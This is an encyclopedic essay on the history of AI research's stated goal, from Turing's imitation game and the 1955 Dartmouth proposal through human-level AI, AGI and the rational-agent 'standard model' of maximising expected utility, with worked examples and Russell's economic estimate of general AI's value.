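# The goal of AI research: from maximising intelligence to building beneficial machines

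## How the founders of AI stated its goal

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that aims to build machines that can do things people use their intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem or holding a conversation. The name dates from 1955. For several decades after that, people usually described the goal of the work as building machines that could do more of what a human mind can do. Since about 2008, professional societies, companies, open letters and textbooks have increasingly described the goal as beneficial AI, which is judged by whether it serves human interests and not by its performance alone.

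It is hard to tell whether AI researchers have really changed their view of the purpose of their work, because the goal a field states can differ from what it rewards. A stated goal is what a field, an institution or a researcher says the work is for. What the field rewards is the kind of result that gets a paper accepted, a grant renewed or a product sold. A medical school, for example, may sincerely state that it exists to heal the sick while promoting its staff for their publications.

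Funding proposals, textbooks, mission statements and surveys of researchers show what AI researchers say their goals are. What the field rewards can be seen in its published papers, prizes, budgets and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to compare AI systems. Some documents, such as grant proposals, are evidence of both, because they record what researchers say they want and what they expect a funder to pay for. One of AI's two best-known founding documents is a grant proposal, requesting $13,500.

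### Turing changes the question

The other document is a philosophy paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) published five years before the field had a name. Turing proposed to consider whether machines can think, but almost at once replaced that question with a game. He reasoned that if the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" decided the answer, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd.

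In the imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, the machine's rival is a man, and the machine has to give the answers a man would naturally give. Turing liked the arrangement because it drew a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual abilities. The machine isn't penalised for having no skin, and the interrogator can still ask about almost anything, from sonnets to chess.

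Turing first asked the philosophical question of whether any imaginable digital computer could do well at the imitation game. By the end of the paper he had moved to the practical problem of how to program machines to play it. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Part of the education would use rewards and punishments. The machine would be built so that it became more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward, and less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)". Researchers now call such a criterion an objective, meaning the quantity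 or end state that people build or train a machine to achieve.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which is the nearest thing in the paper to a goal for a whole field.

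Replacing the original question with the game had drawbacks, and Turing knew about some of them. The game leaves out consciousness. Turing quoted a Professor Jefferson, who had argued that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing replied that on the most extreme version of this view, nobody could know that another person thinks either. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question. The game also leaves out thinking unlike a human's, so a machine might think well and still fail to pass for a man. Turing called this objection very strong and answered only that it need not trouble anybody if a machine does succeed at the game.

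Turing gave much less attention to whether success would be a good thing. He came closest in his reply to what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He judged the argument too slight to need refuting and offered its adherents consolation instead. This was fair, since a dreadful outcome can still be possible, but he did not go on to discuss the consequences themselves, although in 1951 he would warn that machines might one day take control. Later readers have mostly taken the imitation game as a test of intelligence. As a statement of aim, it gives researchers the target of human performance in conversation but does not explain why they should pursue it.

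### The Dartmouth proposal

The first known use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" is in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to help pay for ten men to study the subject for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy was a young mathematician at Dartmouth, and Marvin Minsky, at Harvard, had written a doctoral thesis on neural nets. Their colleagues were Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM and had helped design one of its main computers, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded the mathematical theory of information.

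The Rockefeller Foundation offered them less than they asked for: $7,500 for five weeks. In his reply, now held at the Rockefeller Archive Center, Robert Morison, the Foundation's director of biological and medical research, explained that his colleagues found this new field of "mathematical models for thought" hard to grasp and would go no further than a "modest gamble".

The proposal rests on a conjecture by McCarthy and colleagues that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could, in principle, be described so exactly that someone could build a machine to simulate it. This assumes that minds can be described exactly and that an exact description is enough to build from. They defended neither claim at length, and "in principle" committed them to no date for the whole programme. They were bolder about the summer itself. They would try to find out how machines could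 use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these by the end of the summer.

The Dartmouth proposal listed seven aspects of the problem. Two concerned computation itself: how to write programs that take full advantage of existing computers (the founders thought programming was a bigger obstacle than hardware), and how to measure the size of a calculation, so that a program need not try every possible answer in turn. The other five were language, artificial neural networks that could form concepts, forming abstractions from sensory data, the role of randomness in creative thought, and self-improvement.

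The Dartmouth proposal covers self-improvement in three sentences. It says that a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out activities best described as improving itself, that some existing schemes for this deserve study, and that the question could probably be studied in the abstract as well. The proposal lists self-improvement as one more ability, without discussing where the process might lead or whether anybody should limit it.

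Each of the four also described what he wanted to work on. Minsky's plan most resembles later AI. He described a machine with channels for input and output, placed in an environment and given "a criterion of 'success' or 'failure'", which would come to show goal-seeking behaviour through trial and error. He hoped it would build an internal model of its surroundings and test solutions there before trying them in the world. Researchers now call such a machine an agent, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Half a century later, the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined AI itself as the study of agents, a definition Rapaport quotes in *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Minsky took the criterion of success as given and did not discuss who would choose it, or what would happen if they chose the wrong one.

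The four also did not discuss what intelligent machines would be for. The proposal lists budget items as small as $150 for duplicating but has nothing on who would use the machines or whether they would do good or harm. One shouldn't read too much into this, since mathematicians do not usually set out their views on society in a request for a summer's salaries, and the four may have thought the value of such machines too obvious to mention. The doubt Morison expressed in his letter was about whether the field was clear enough to fund, not about its effects. Still, someone with only the proposal as a guide could decide whether the project had succeeded without asking whether it had made anyone better off.

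The founders wrote about what is now called capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, whatever the tasks are for. Because their conjecture covers every feature of intelligence, the natural end point of their programme is what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do, though researchers dispute the exact definition. The proposal has no counterpart to alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or people in general intend. Those groups may well intend different things, which is one reason the term is problematic.

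### A name and a brand

The usual account dates the origin of AI to the summer of 1956. According to *A Short History of AI*, part of a 2016 report from Stanford University's AI100 study, the field was "officially born and christened" at Dartmouth, and the idea of simulating aspects of intelligence has driven it ever since.

In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a short memoir, McCarthy recalled that most participants stayed only briefly, that there was "no real joint work", and that people already working on AI mostly carried on as before. In his view, continuous work on AI had begun in 1954 with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who together with a colleague brought to the meeting a program for proving theorems in logic. McCarthy warned readers that he had checked no documents, and he did misremember the sum requested, as $15,000. He thought the summer had mainly achieved the name "artificial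 intelligence". He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume, and Shannon wanted a modest title that didn't hint at machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and in naming the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". Newell and Simon went on calling their own work "complex information processing" for some years. Eventually, McCarthy wrote, people in the field accepted the importance of putting the long-term goal into its name.

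By McCarthy's account, the name itself stated a goal, and he chose it over blander ones partly for effect. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that AI "began as a brand", which researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty aims, win support and strengthen their position within the new discipline of computer science. He also disputes that the aim was as bold as it sounds. In 1949 the popular writer Edmund Berkeley had told readers that every computer was already a thinking machine, because it handled information and controlled the order of its own operations. The founders of AI retreated from that claim and counted as thought only activities that were hard to program, such as learning or using language. Jonnie Penn's Cambridge thesis, *Inventing Intelligence*, examines the part early American AI played in systems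 of societal control, a subject the proposal does not discuss.

If AI was a brand, it was successful for a time. Haigh counts eleven winners in the first decade of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and four of them (Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon) came from AI. By his account, the laboratories produced celebrated demonstration programs that worked only in narrow situations, though teachers went on showing them to students for generations. The work of lasting use was largely a by-product. McCarthy designed the programming language Lisp to support his projects, and he pressed for time-sharing, which let many people use one expensive computer at once. By the early 1970s military and government funders had grown reluctant to pay for some of the best-known projects because the promises had not come true. The stated goal had helped bring in support, but it also gave funders a standard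 by which to withdraw it.

### Explaining minds and building machines

The founders' goal was also ambiguous about whether the purpose of simulating intelligence was to find out how the mind works or to build a machine that does what minds do. The founders wanted both, and Rochester's contribution to the Dartmouth proposal, submitted by McCarthy and colleagues, states the two aims together.

Rochester wanted to build something, and asked "how can I make a machine which will exhibit originality" in solving problems. He could either discover how the brain manages originality and copy it, or take some class of real problems that call for originality and write a program to solve them. He thought either approach would probably work in the end, but he could not tell which would be quicker or how many "years or generations" it might take. He had mostly pursued the first, simulating networks of neurons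 on a computer to test a theory of how the brain forms concepts, and his first experiments had forced him to revise the theory. This work used the computer to study the mind, and it would have been worth doing even if it had led to no useful machine.

Later writers stated the aims separately, and Rapaport quotes several of them. Nils Nilsson's 1971 textbook gave the goal as "to build machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence". In 1977, Margaret Boden defined AI as the use of programs to better understand intelligence in general and human thought in particular. McCarthy had taken a third position in 1974, writing that the main scientific activity of AI is or should be the study of information and problem solving "independently of applications" and of how animals or humans happen to do it.

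The founders of AI hoped that the same techniques would serve every purpose, so for a while nobody had to choose between goals. Newell and Simon's method treated reasoning as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, with rules of thumb to prune the unpromising branches. It worked startlingly well on textbook theorems in logic, and they could also present it as an account of how people reason. But the method gave disappointing results when they extended it to other situations. Haigh reports that later theorem provers far outperformed theirs with techniques that made no claim to mirror human thought, and that chess programs came to beat grandmasters by methods quite unlike any that people plausibly use. By then, someone could build a stronger chess program without a theory of how people play chess.

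## The view that AI should make machines as intelligent as possible

Once chess programs could beat grandmasters without playing anything like them, AI researchers had to decide what they were aiming for. They could keep trying to match the full range of human abilities by whatever methods worked, or they could try to build machines that make good decisions of any kind, instead of using people as the standard. Many researchers have held one of these views, and plenty have held both. On either view, a better machine is a more intelligent one, and its users decide what to do with it.

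### Human-level intelligence as the target

In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell announced that the world already contained machines that think, learn and create, and predicted that "in a visible future" such machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind has. In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) quotes this forecast to show that general-purpose AI has been the field's long-term goal from the beginning. He defines general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform well at any task that people, or groups of people, can perform well.

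Newell and Simon pursued this aim with a program called the General Problem Solver. It treated every problem as turning one expression into another by a fixed set of permitted steps, as a student does when solving an equation, but few of the problems people face come with such a set. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy judged Newell and Simon over-optimistic because their idea of what human-level intelligence requires was too simple.

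Other founders also made predictions. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* McCarthy was more careful, telling a newspaper in 1977 that the job needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take between five and 500 years. In *What's Left to Do in Artificial Intelligence* (1988), he still described the main goal of AI research as making computer programs as intelligent as people, but admitted that Turing's hope of getting there by 2000 now looked unlikely.

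By then most of the work had a narrower aim. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) describes a major shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were very competent within one limited area of expertise. A well-known example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It was not designed for unrelated tasks, such as playing chess, and could not do them.

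In *Routes to the Summit*, Nils Nilsson, who had helped to build one of the first mobile robots, later told this history as a mountaineering story. The early climbers set off cheerfully and found the first pitches fairly easy. When the climb became harder, some gave up on the summit and declared it nobler to use their equipment to help people along the way. The rest went back to improve their equipment, and did it so well that still more of them left for "green valleys", where they applied it to biology, business and defence. So researchers left the original goal partly because they had failed to reach it and partly because their methods had become useful for other things. Disappointed funders also encouraged them to leave it, notably in Britain after the mathematician James Lighthill's critical report of 1973.

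The way people used the term "AI" made the narrow successes look smaller than they were. Rapaport quotes an early definition of AI as the collective name for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer, and points out that by this definition a problem stops being AI as soon as somebody solves it. Engineers now routinely use automated reasoning to check chip designs before production, and drivers use search algorithms to find routes, but few people would cite either as evidence that the founders' project is going well.

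### Two complaints from the old guard

Nilsson thought the field should return to its earlier goal of general intelligence. In 1995 he claimed that AI was starting another transition, in which researchers would again build programs of general, humanlike competence and give them specialised programs to use as tools. The following year he challenged the field to build a robot errand-runner for an ordinary office building, a challenge he repeats in his history of AI, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010). The robot would have to do, or learn to do, any task that people could reasonably expect of it given its sensors and limbs, and it would have to work for a year without going back to the factory. Nilsson set this challenge because he doubted that the robot's programmers could anticipate all the tasks.

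In 2005 Nilsson proposed a more general standard, the "employment test", in the paper *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. In an extract printed in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he lists a sample from an American jobs register that includes paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, marriage counsellor and geographer. He expected colleagues, even some who wanted human-level AI, to protest that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

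Unlike Turing's game, which a machine either wins or loses, the employment test lets researchers measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines do acceptably. It also makes the consequences of success much plainer. In an essay on the dangers of the goal of human-level AI, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson's remark that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Nilsson was explaining what the goal involves, and went on to call for a focused effort to reach it.

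In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, which he drafted in the 1990s and published in a journal in 2007, McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing results had led many people to "mistakenly redefine AI" and count a program as a success even if a person had to do the hardest part of the job first.

McCarthy thought the hard part was deciding which facts matter. A scientific theory covers what he called a bounded informatic situation, in which somebody has already decided which facts to take into account. An astronomer who calculates a comet's orbit from gravity alone has chosen to ignore the gas escaping from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to write a new theory. McCarthy thought almost all experimental work in AI, and maybe all of it, had the same limitation. Human beings live in what he called the common-sense informatic situation, where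 any fact might turn out to be relevant.

He illustrated this with a physics exam that asks students to find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner wants them to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, compare the length of the barometer's shadow with the building's, or offer the barometer to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. Anyone marking these answers needs to know some physics and something about roofs, shadows and janitors, and nobody could write out all of that knowledge in advance.

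Large language models now answer open-ended questions of this kind every day. They learned to do this from enormous amounts of text, whereas McCarthy had put most of his own effort into logic. In lecture slides from 2004, he noted that a system that learns or evolves might achieve human-level performance without anybody coming to understand how to represent the information it uses. If a system based on logic achieved it, people would have that understanding too. Lacking it is a serious loss for someone who wants AI to explain intelligence, but makes no difference to someone who only wants the machine.

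It is hard to say how far Nilsson and McCarthy were right that the field had lost its aim. The roboticist Brooks (2018) thinks that the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI in its first sixty years. Neither side offers a count, and they could all be right, because a researcher can enter a field for one reason and spend a career on something else that pays. Specialised work may also have been a better route to human-level intelligence than Nilsson feared. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, after testing its ideas mainly on machine translation, the sort of specialised problem that had looked like a detour.

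### How the goal got a new name

By the 1990s, "artificial intelligence" covered so much specialised software that people who still wanted the field's original goal needed another name for it. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but few AI researchers noticed. In about 2002, Shane Legg suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel, who was looking for a title for a collection of essays. It then spread, helped by a conference series that began in 2008.

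For a while, the old and new names for much the same ambition were both in use. In 2007 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed a paper by Goertzel with "human-level artificial general intelligence" in its title. McCarthy's paper on human-level AI starts on the next page, according to the page numbers in Proulx's (2007) summary of it.

Companies then took up the name. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with the aim of building general intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This is close to Nilsson's employment test but sets a higher bar, since the machines must do the work better than people, not just acceptably. Scientific American reported that by the 2020s companies such as OpenAI were presenting AGI as the ultimate goal of AI research as a whole.

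Definitions of AGI differed. According to IBM, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper surveyed the existing definitions and found several kinds, including passing for human in conversation, being conscious, resembling the brain, and matching people on cognitive tasks. Because these are very different achievements, a company can announce AGI as its goal without specifying what would count as reaching it, and can revise the definition as it gets closer. McCarthy and Nilsson had instead wanted a goal demanding enough for researchers to see how far they still had to go.

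### Acting rationally

Other researchers stopped using human beings as the standard. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* was first published in 1995, and a large share of the field has since learned from it. It sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether they measure the machine against people or an ideal of rationality, which gives four possible goals.

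| | By the standard of people | By the standard of rationality |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | The program goes through the same steps as a human mind, and psychologists can check this by experiment. | The program draws correct conclusions from what it knows, by the rules of logic. |
| **Acting** | The program's behaviour passes for a person's, as in Turing's imitation game. | The program does whatever it can expect to achieve its objective best. |

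Rochester's simulated neurons in the Dartmouth proposal belong to the approach of thinking as people do, and McCarthy's logic-based programs mostly belong to the approach of thinking rationally. Russell and Norvig chose acting rationally. They define AI as the study of agents and specify "rational-agent design".

One reason AI researchers chose this goal over imitating people is that people make mistakes, and a good imitation has to include them. Turing noted that a machine playing his imitation game would have to get some sums wrong on purpose, or its accuracy would give it away. This is no use to an engineer who wants correct sums. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a later chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig compare the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether they can fly or swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim,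 and this makes no difference to the people who design them. Most AI researchers, they report, do not care whether anyone calls their program's intelligence real or simulated, as long as the program works.

Logic avoids human error, but it covers too little. It can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the conclusion was worth drawing. In most real situations, someone has to act even though nobody can prove which action is correct. Some sensible behaviour, such as pulling one's hand off a hot stove, involves no reasoning. Because correct reasoning is one good way of acting rationally, Russell and Norvig could keep everything useful in the logical approach while treating it as part of a broader account of rational action.

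Rational action also had an existing mathematical theory. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, proposing that people should weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, the value an outcome has for the person concerned. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. If that person preferred water to tea instead, they might pay a little each time to swap water for coffee, coffee for tea, and tea for water, and end up with the original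 drink and less money.

McCarthy held nearly the same view but did not give up on human-level AI. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, his guide for laymen, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and added that AI need not be limited to methods that people can observe in living things.

### The formula and what fits it

By the rational standard, as Russell states it, a machine is more intelligent the better its choices serve its objectives, judged by what one could expect when it made them. To make this exact, one assigns each possible outcome *s* a number U(s), its utility, and estimates the probability P(s | a) that the outcome will follow if the machine takes action *a*. The expected utility of the action is then

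EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

where the sign Σ means that one adds up the products over all the possible outcomes. A rational agent takes the action for which this total is highest.

Suppose a robot carries blood samples across a hospital. Its designers want the samples to arrive quickly, so they set the utility at minus one for every minute of the journey. The robot can use a short corridor, which takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 40 if trolleys block it, or a longer route that always takes 18 minutes. The chance of a blockage is one in five. The short corridor has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−40) = −16, and the longer route has −18, so the robot takes the corridor.

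Now suppose that samples spoil after half an hour, so the designers set the utility of a 40-minute journey at −100. The corridor scores 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−100) = −28, and the robot goes the long way round. It has the same map, probabilities and skill at arithmetic as before. It behaves differently because the designers gave it a different objective, and the formula can't be used to work out which objective is right.

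Russell calls this way of working the standard model. People define a fixed objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. A wide range of researchers routinely work this way, including many who have never thought of their programs as rational agents.

Search is the oldest case. The programmer supplies a goal and a cost for each step, and the program looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost that reaches the goal. In a simple search problem each action has only one possible result, so every probability in the formula is one and the program only has to minimise the cost. Satellite navigation works this way. The number of possible sequences grows enormously with their length, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they avoid looking at most of them. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a closely related method.

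In supervised learning, the program receives examples that people have labelled, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and has to find a rule for labelling new ones. The "action" is the label, and the designers supply a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of error. If every error has a penalty of 1, a filter that gets 30 messages wrong out of 1,000 has an average loss of 0.03, and training adjusts the filter to reduce this average. Loss is utility with the sign reversed, so minimising loss maximises utility. If the designers decide that hiding a genuine message is ten times worse than letting spam through, they can make the penalty for it ten times larger, and training will produce a more cautious filter. A language model such as GPT-3 learns in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself, because the model has to predict the next word.

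Reinforcement learning is the closest to Turing's scheme of educating a machine by rewards and punishments. The program acts, receives a reward, finds itself in a new situation and acts again, and it has to learn a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The designers supply the rewards and a discount factor γ between zero and one, which makes later rewards count for less. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

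r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes three steps later counts as 7.29, so the program will put up with a short delay for a larger reward but not with an endless one. Economists and operations researchers began the study of such problems, and Russell reports that their methods typically handled up to about a million situations. Reinforcement learning has coped with the game of Go, which has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions. Developers of large language models now usually combine the two kinds of learning. They train a model first to predict text, and then reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct.

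The standard model gave AI a common language with several older disciplines, since control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility or welfare. It also gave researchers an easy division of labour. A researcher who invents a better learning algorithm can show that it scores higher on the given objective, publish the result, and leave the choice of objective to whoever uses the algorithm.

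### Doing the best one can with a limited computer

Nobody can build a machine that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, because working out which action that is takes time. A chess program would have to follow every possible continuation to the end of the game. If the hospital robot needs five minutes to calculate the perfect route, and that route is only two minutes faster than a rough one, it should set off at once on the rough one.

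Simon's response to this was to say that people look for an option that is good enough and then stop looking. Russell and his colleague Devika Subramanian, in work from the 1990s, kept the idea of the best but applied it to programs and not to actions. On their account a machine has bounded optimality if it runs the program that does at least as well as any other that its hardware could run. If V(p) is the expected utility of running program *p* on a given machine, in the surroundings where the machine will actually operate, then the aim is to find

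p* = the program *p* with the highest V(p), among all those that the machine can run.

V(p) already accounts for the time a program spends thinking, since a program that takes too long to decide will do badly. An error is no longer a sign of bad design if every program that avoided it would have done worse overall.

Russell and Norvig give an informal version of bounded optimality when they describe AI as "the quest for the best agent program on a given architecture". They point out that this makes AI possible by definition. A memory of *k* bits can hold only 2ᵏ different programs, so in theory one could test them all and keep the best. In practice there are far too many to test. Ten bits allow 1,024 programs, but 300 bits allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and an ordinary phone has many billions of bits. Bounded optimality therefore sets a standard for judging programs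 but offers little help in finding a good one.

The definition of a rational agent does not require a machine to be general. A thermostat counts as an agent, and a very simple program may be the best one for running it. A machine comes close to what Simon and Newell had in mind only if it does well across a very wide range of environments and objectives, and some theorists have built formal measures of intelligence on this idea. The definition also doesn't stop at the human level. Russell doubts that there will be a single moment when AI "exceeds human intelligence", because machines' abilities are so uneven. A chess program plans very well but remembers nothing, while a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan. He expects that by the time machines have every human ability, they will be far ahead of people in many of them. Researchers who aim at human-level intelligence could in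 principle reach that goal, but those who aim at rational agents can always look for a better program or a faster computer.

### The case for making intelligence the goal

The most practical argument is that one general machine is more useful than a large collection of specialised ones. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) quotes Turing making this point about computers. He explains that a universal machine removes the need for "an infinity of different machines doing different jobs". People used to build separate devices for calculating tides and sorting census cards, and now they write separate programs for the same device. With a generally intelligent machine, they would not even have to write the programs, because they could explain what they wanted.

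Russell has tried to put a value on this by asking what it would be worth to raise everyone on Earth to a standard of living that would seem respectable in a developed country. Somewhat arbitrarily, as he admits, he takes this to be the standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Russell values the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion today, using a discount rate of 5 per cent. Dividing the additional $674 trillion a year by 0.05 gives this figure, assuming the income starts immediately and lasts for ever. His figure falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to arrive in full, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty.

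In his account, the machines would raise output per person tenfold by using existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale, without having to invent anything revolutionary. The last tenfold rise, from 1820 to 2010, needed railways, electricity, computers and other new technologies. At present, anyone who wants to build a bridge has to assemble specialists in several disciplines and organise them through layers of contractors. General-purpose machines would all have access to the same knowledge and skills and would differ only in their bodies, with legs for a building site and wheels for moving freight. In principle, everyone could have the equivalent of a whole organisation at their disposal, whether to improve crop yields, teach children to read or cook dinner for a hundred guests.

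The exact figure deserves little weight. A discount rate of 10 per cent would halve it, and it leaves out the cost of the machines and of any harm they do. It also depends on the gains reaching everybody. Russell warns that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology, and that land and other things in fixed supply would become relatively more expensive. But one could cut the estimate by 99 per cent and still have $135 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The argument is more striking because Russell makes it in the same essay in which he calls the standard model a mistake.

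This is also an argument about benefit. The $13.5 quadrillion is the value of people's higher incomes, and machine intelligence adds to it only by raising those incomes. The argument therefore gives a reason to want intelligent machines only if people can direct them to good use.

Defenders of the goal can answer that users will direct the machines. People disagree deeply about what is good for them, and a computer scientist has no special authority to settle the matter for them. The makers of the first computers did not try to decide what people should use them for, and did not need to. On this view, AI researchers should supply the means and leave the ends to everyone else, as Aristotle's account of deliberation would suggest. Nilsson made a related point about AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's proposal to build human values into machines from the start. Nilsson thought Omohundro's concerns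 were valid, but added that people would first have to agree on what human values are, and that differences of opinion about them often lead to wars.

This answer works well for a tool that does only what its user specifies, but less well for a machine that works out how to reach an objective. The hospital's designers had to notice that samples spoil before they could tell the robot. Russell thinks that people will very rarely state their objectives completely and correctly once machines operate in the real world, and that errors become more dangerous as machines become more capable. Leaving the choice of objectives to users also allows some of them to choose bad ones.

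A common target also helps to organise research. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a better theorem prover and a better face recogniser amount to progress in the field as a whole. A researcher with the employment test in mind can ask what stops machines from doing the next job on the list, and McCarthy's barometer shows a gap that improving specialised programs probably would not have revealed. Human-level intelligence is also almost definite enough to bet on. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, staked $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took the bet.

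Nilsson proposed approaching the goal in stages, to answer the objection that a goal fifty or a hundred years away gives researchers nothing to work on now. He liked Minsky's 1961 suggestion that a learning system needs a graded series of problems, each solvable by fairly simple combinations of the methods it developed for the one before. He also quoted Rodney Brooks, who wanted machines with the object recognition of a two-year-old child, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Machines have not developed in that order. Language models could write competent essays while robots still struggled with manual tasks that six-year-olds find easy. The list was still useful because it drew attention to abilities that adults take for granted and that few specialised programs had needed.

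Nilsson also gave two reasons to expect human-level AI to remain the field's long-term goal despite its critics. Employers will always want machines that can replace more expensive people, and scientists will keep building computer models of the brain to understand it. These are good reasons to think that people will pursue the goal, but they do not show that people should, since an employer's savings may be wages that workers lose.

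Some researchers still defend the goal in nearly its original form. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to develop reinforcement learning, gave a lecture in 2025 on a design he calls the OaK architecture. He repeated the old complaint that AI had to some extent lost its way as it became a huge industry. To get back to true intelligence, he argued, researchers should build agents that learn continually from their own experience and use what they learn to plan. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year, he endorsed McCarthy's definition of intelligence and argued that predicting the next word does not count as having a goal because it doesn't change anything in the world.

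Sutton also told Patel he thought that digital intelligence, or people augmented by it, would inevitably succeed humanity in its present form eventually. He encouraged listeners to see this positively, as a success in humanity's long effort to understand intelligence. Someone who shares his attitude can value intelligent machines for their own sake, whether or not they raise people's incomes.

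## What counts as intelligence in a machine

Sutton's complaint about language models depends on McCarthy's definition of intelligence as part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a model that only predicts text falls short however fluent it is, though its fluency could win Turing's imitation game. Researchers who want to make machines more intelligent have to choose a definition, and the main ones would lead them to build quite different machines.

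### Passing for a person and doing people's work

Turing's game measures how closely a machine's conversation resembles a person's, so a perfect mimic would score highest. Turing admitted that a machine might think well and still lose. Later critics argued that winning might not require thinking at all. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could say in the time allowed, and looks up each answer. The table would be impossibly large to build, but in theory the machine could pass every time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a paper on defining machine intelligence, points out that this objection applies to any test that considers only behaviour.

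The game also has practical faults. The result depends on the judge, and Legg and Hutter mention a contest in which a judge mistook a human for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". In the Loebner competition, which made the game easier by restricting the conversation, the most successful programs concentrated on faking human mistakes.

One proposed replacement for Turing's test was to measure how well a program compresses text, which gives a score instead of a pass or a fail. The better a program predicts the next character, the less space it needs to store a passage. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people would need about 1. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well could predict which replies a person was likely to give, as a player of Turing's game must. Developers now train language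 models on nearly the same task, so it is not surprising that the models converse so well.

Marvin Minsky is usually credited with defining AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. This definition doesn't require a machine to resemble a person. Rapaport lists a similar one from James Slagle's 1971 textbook, in which researchers try to get machines to show behaviour that people call intelligent in human beings. By this standard, the best machine is the one that can do the most such tasks, by any method.

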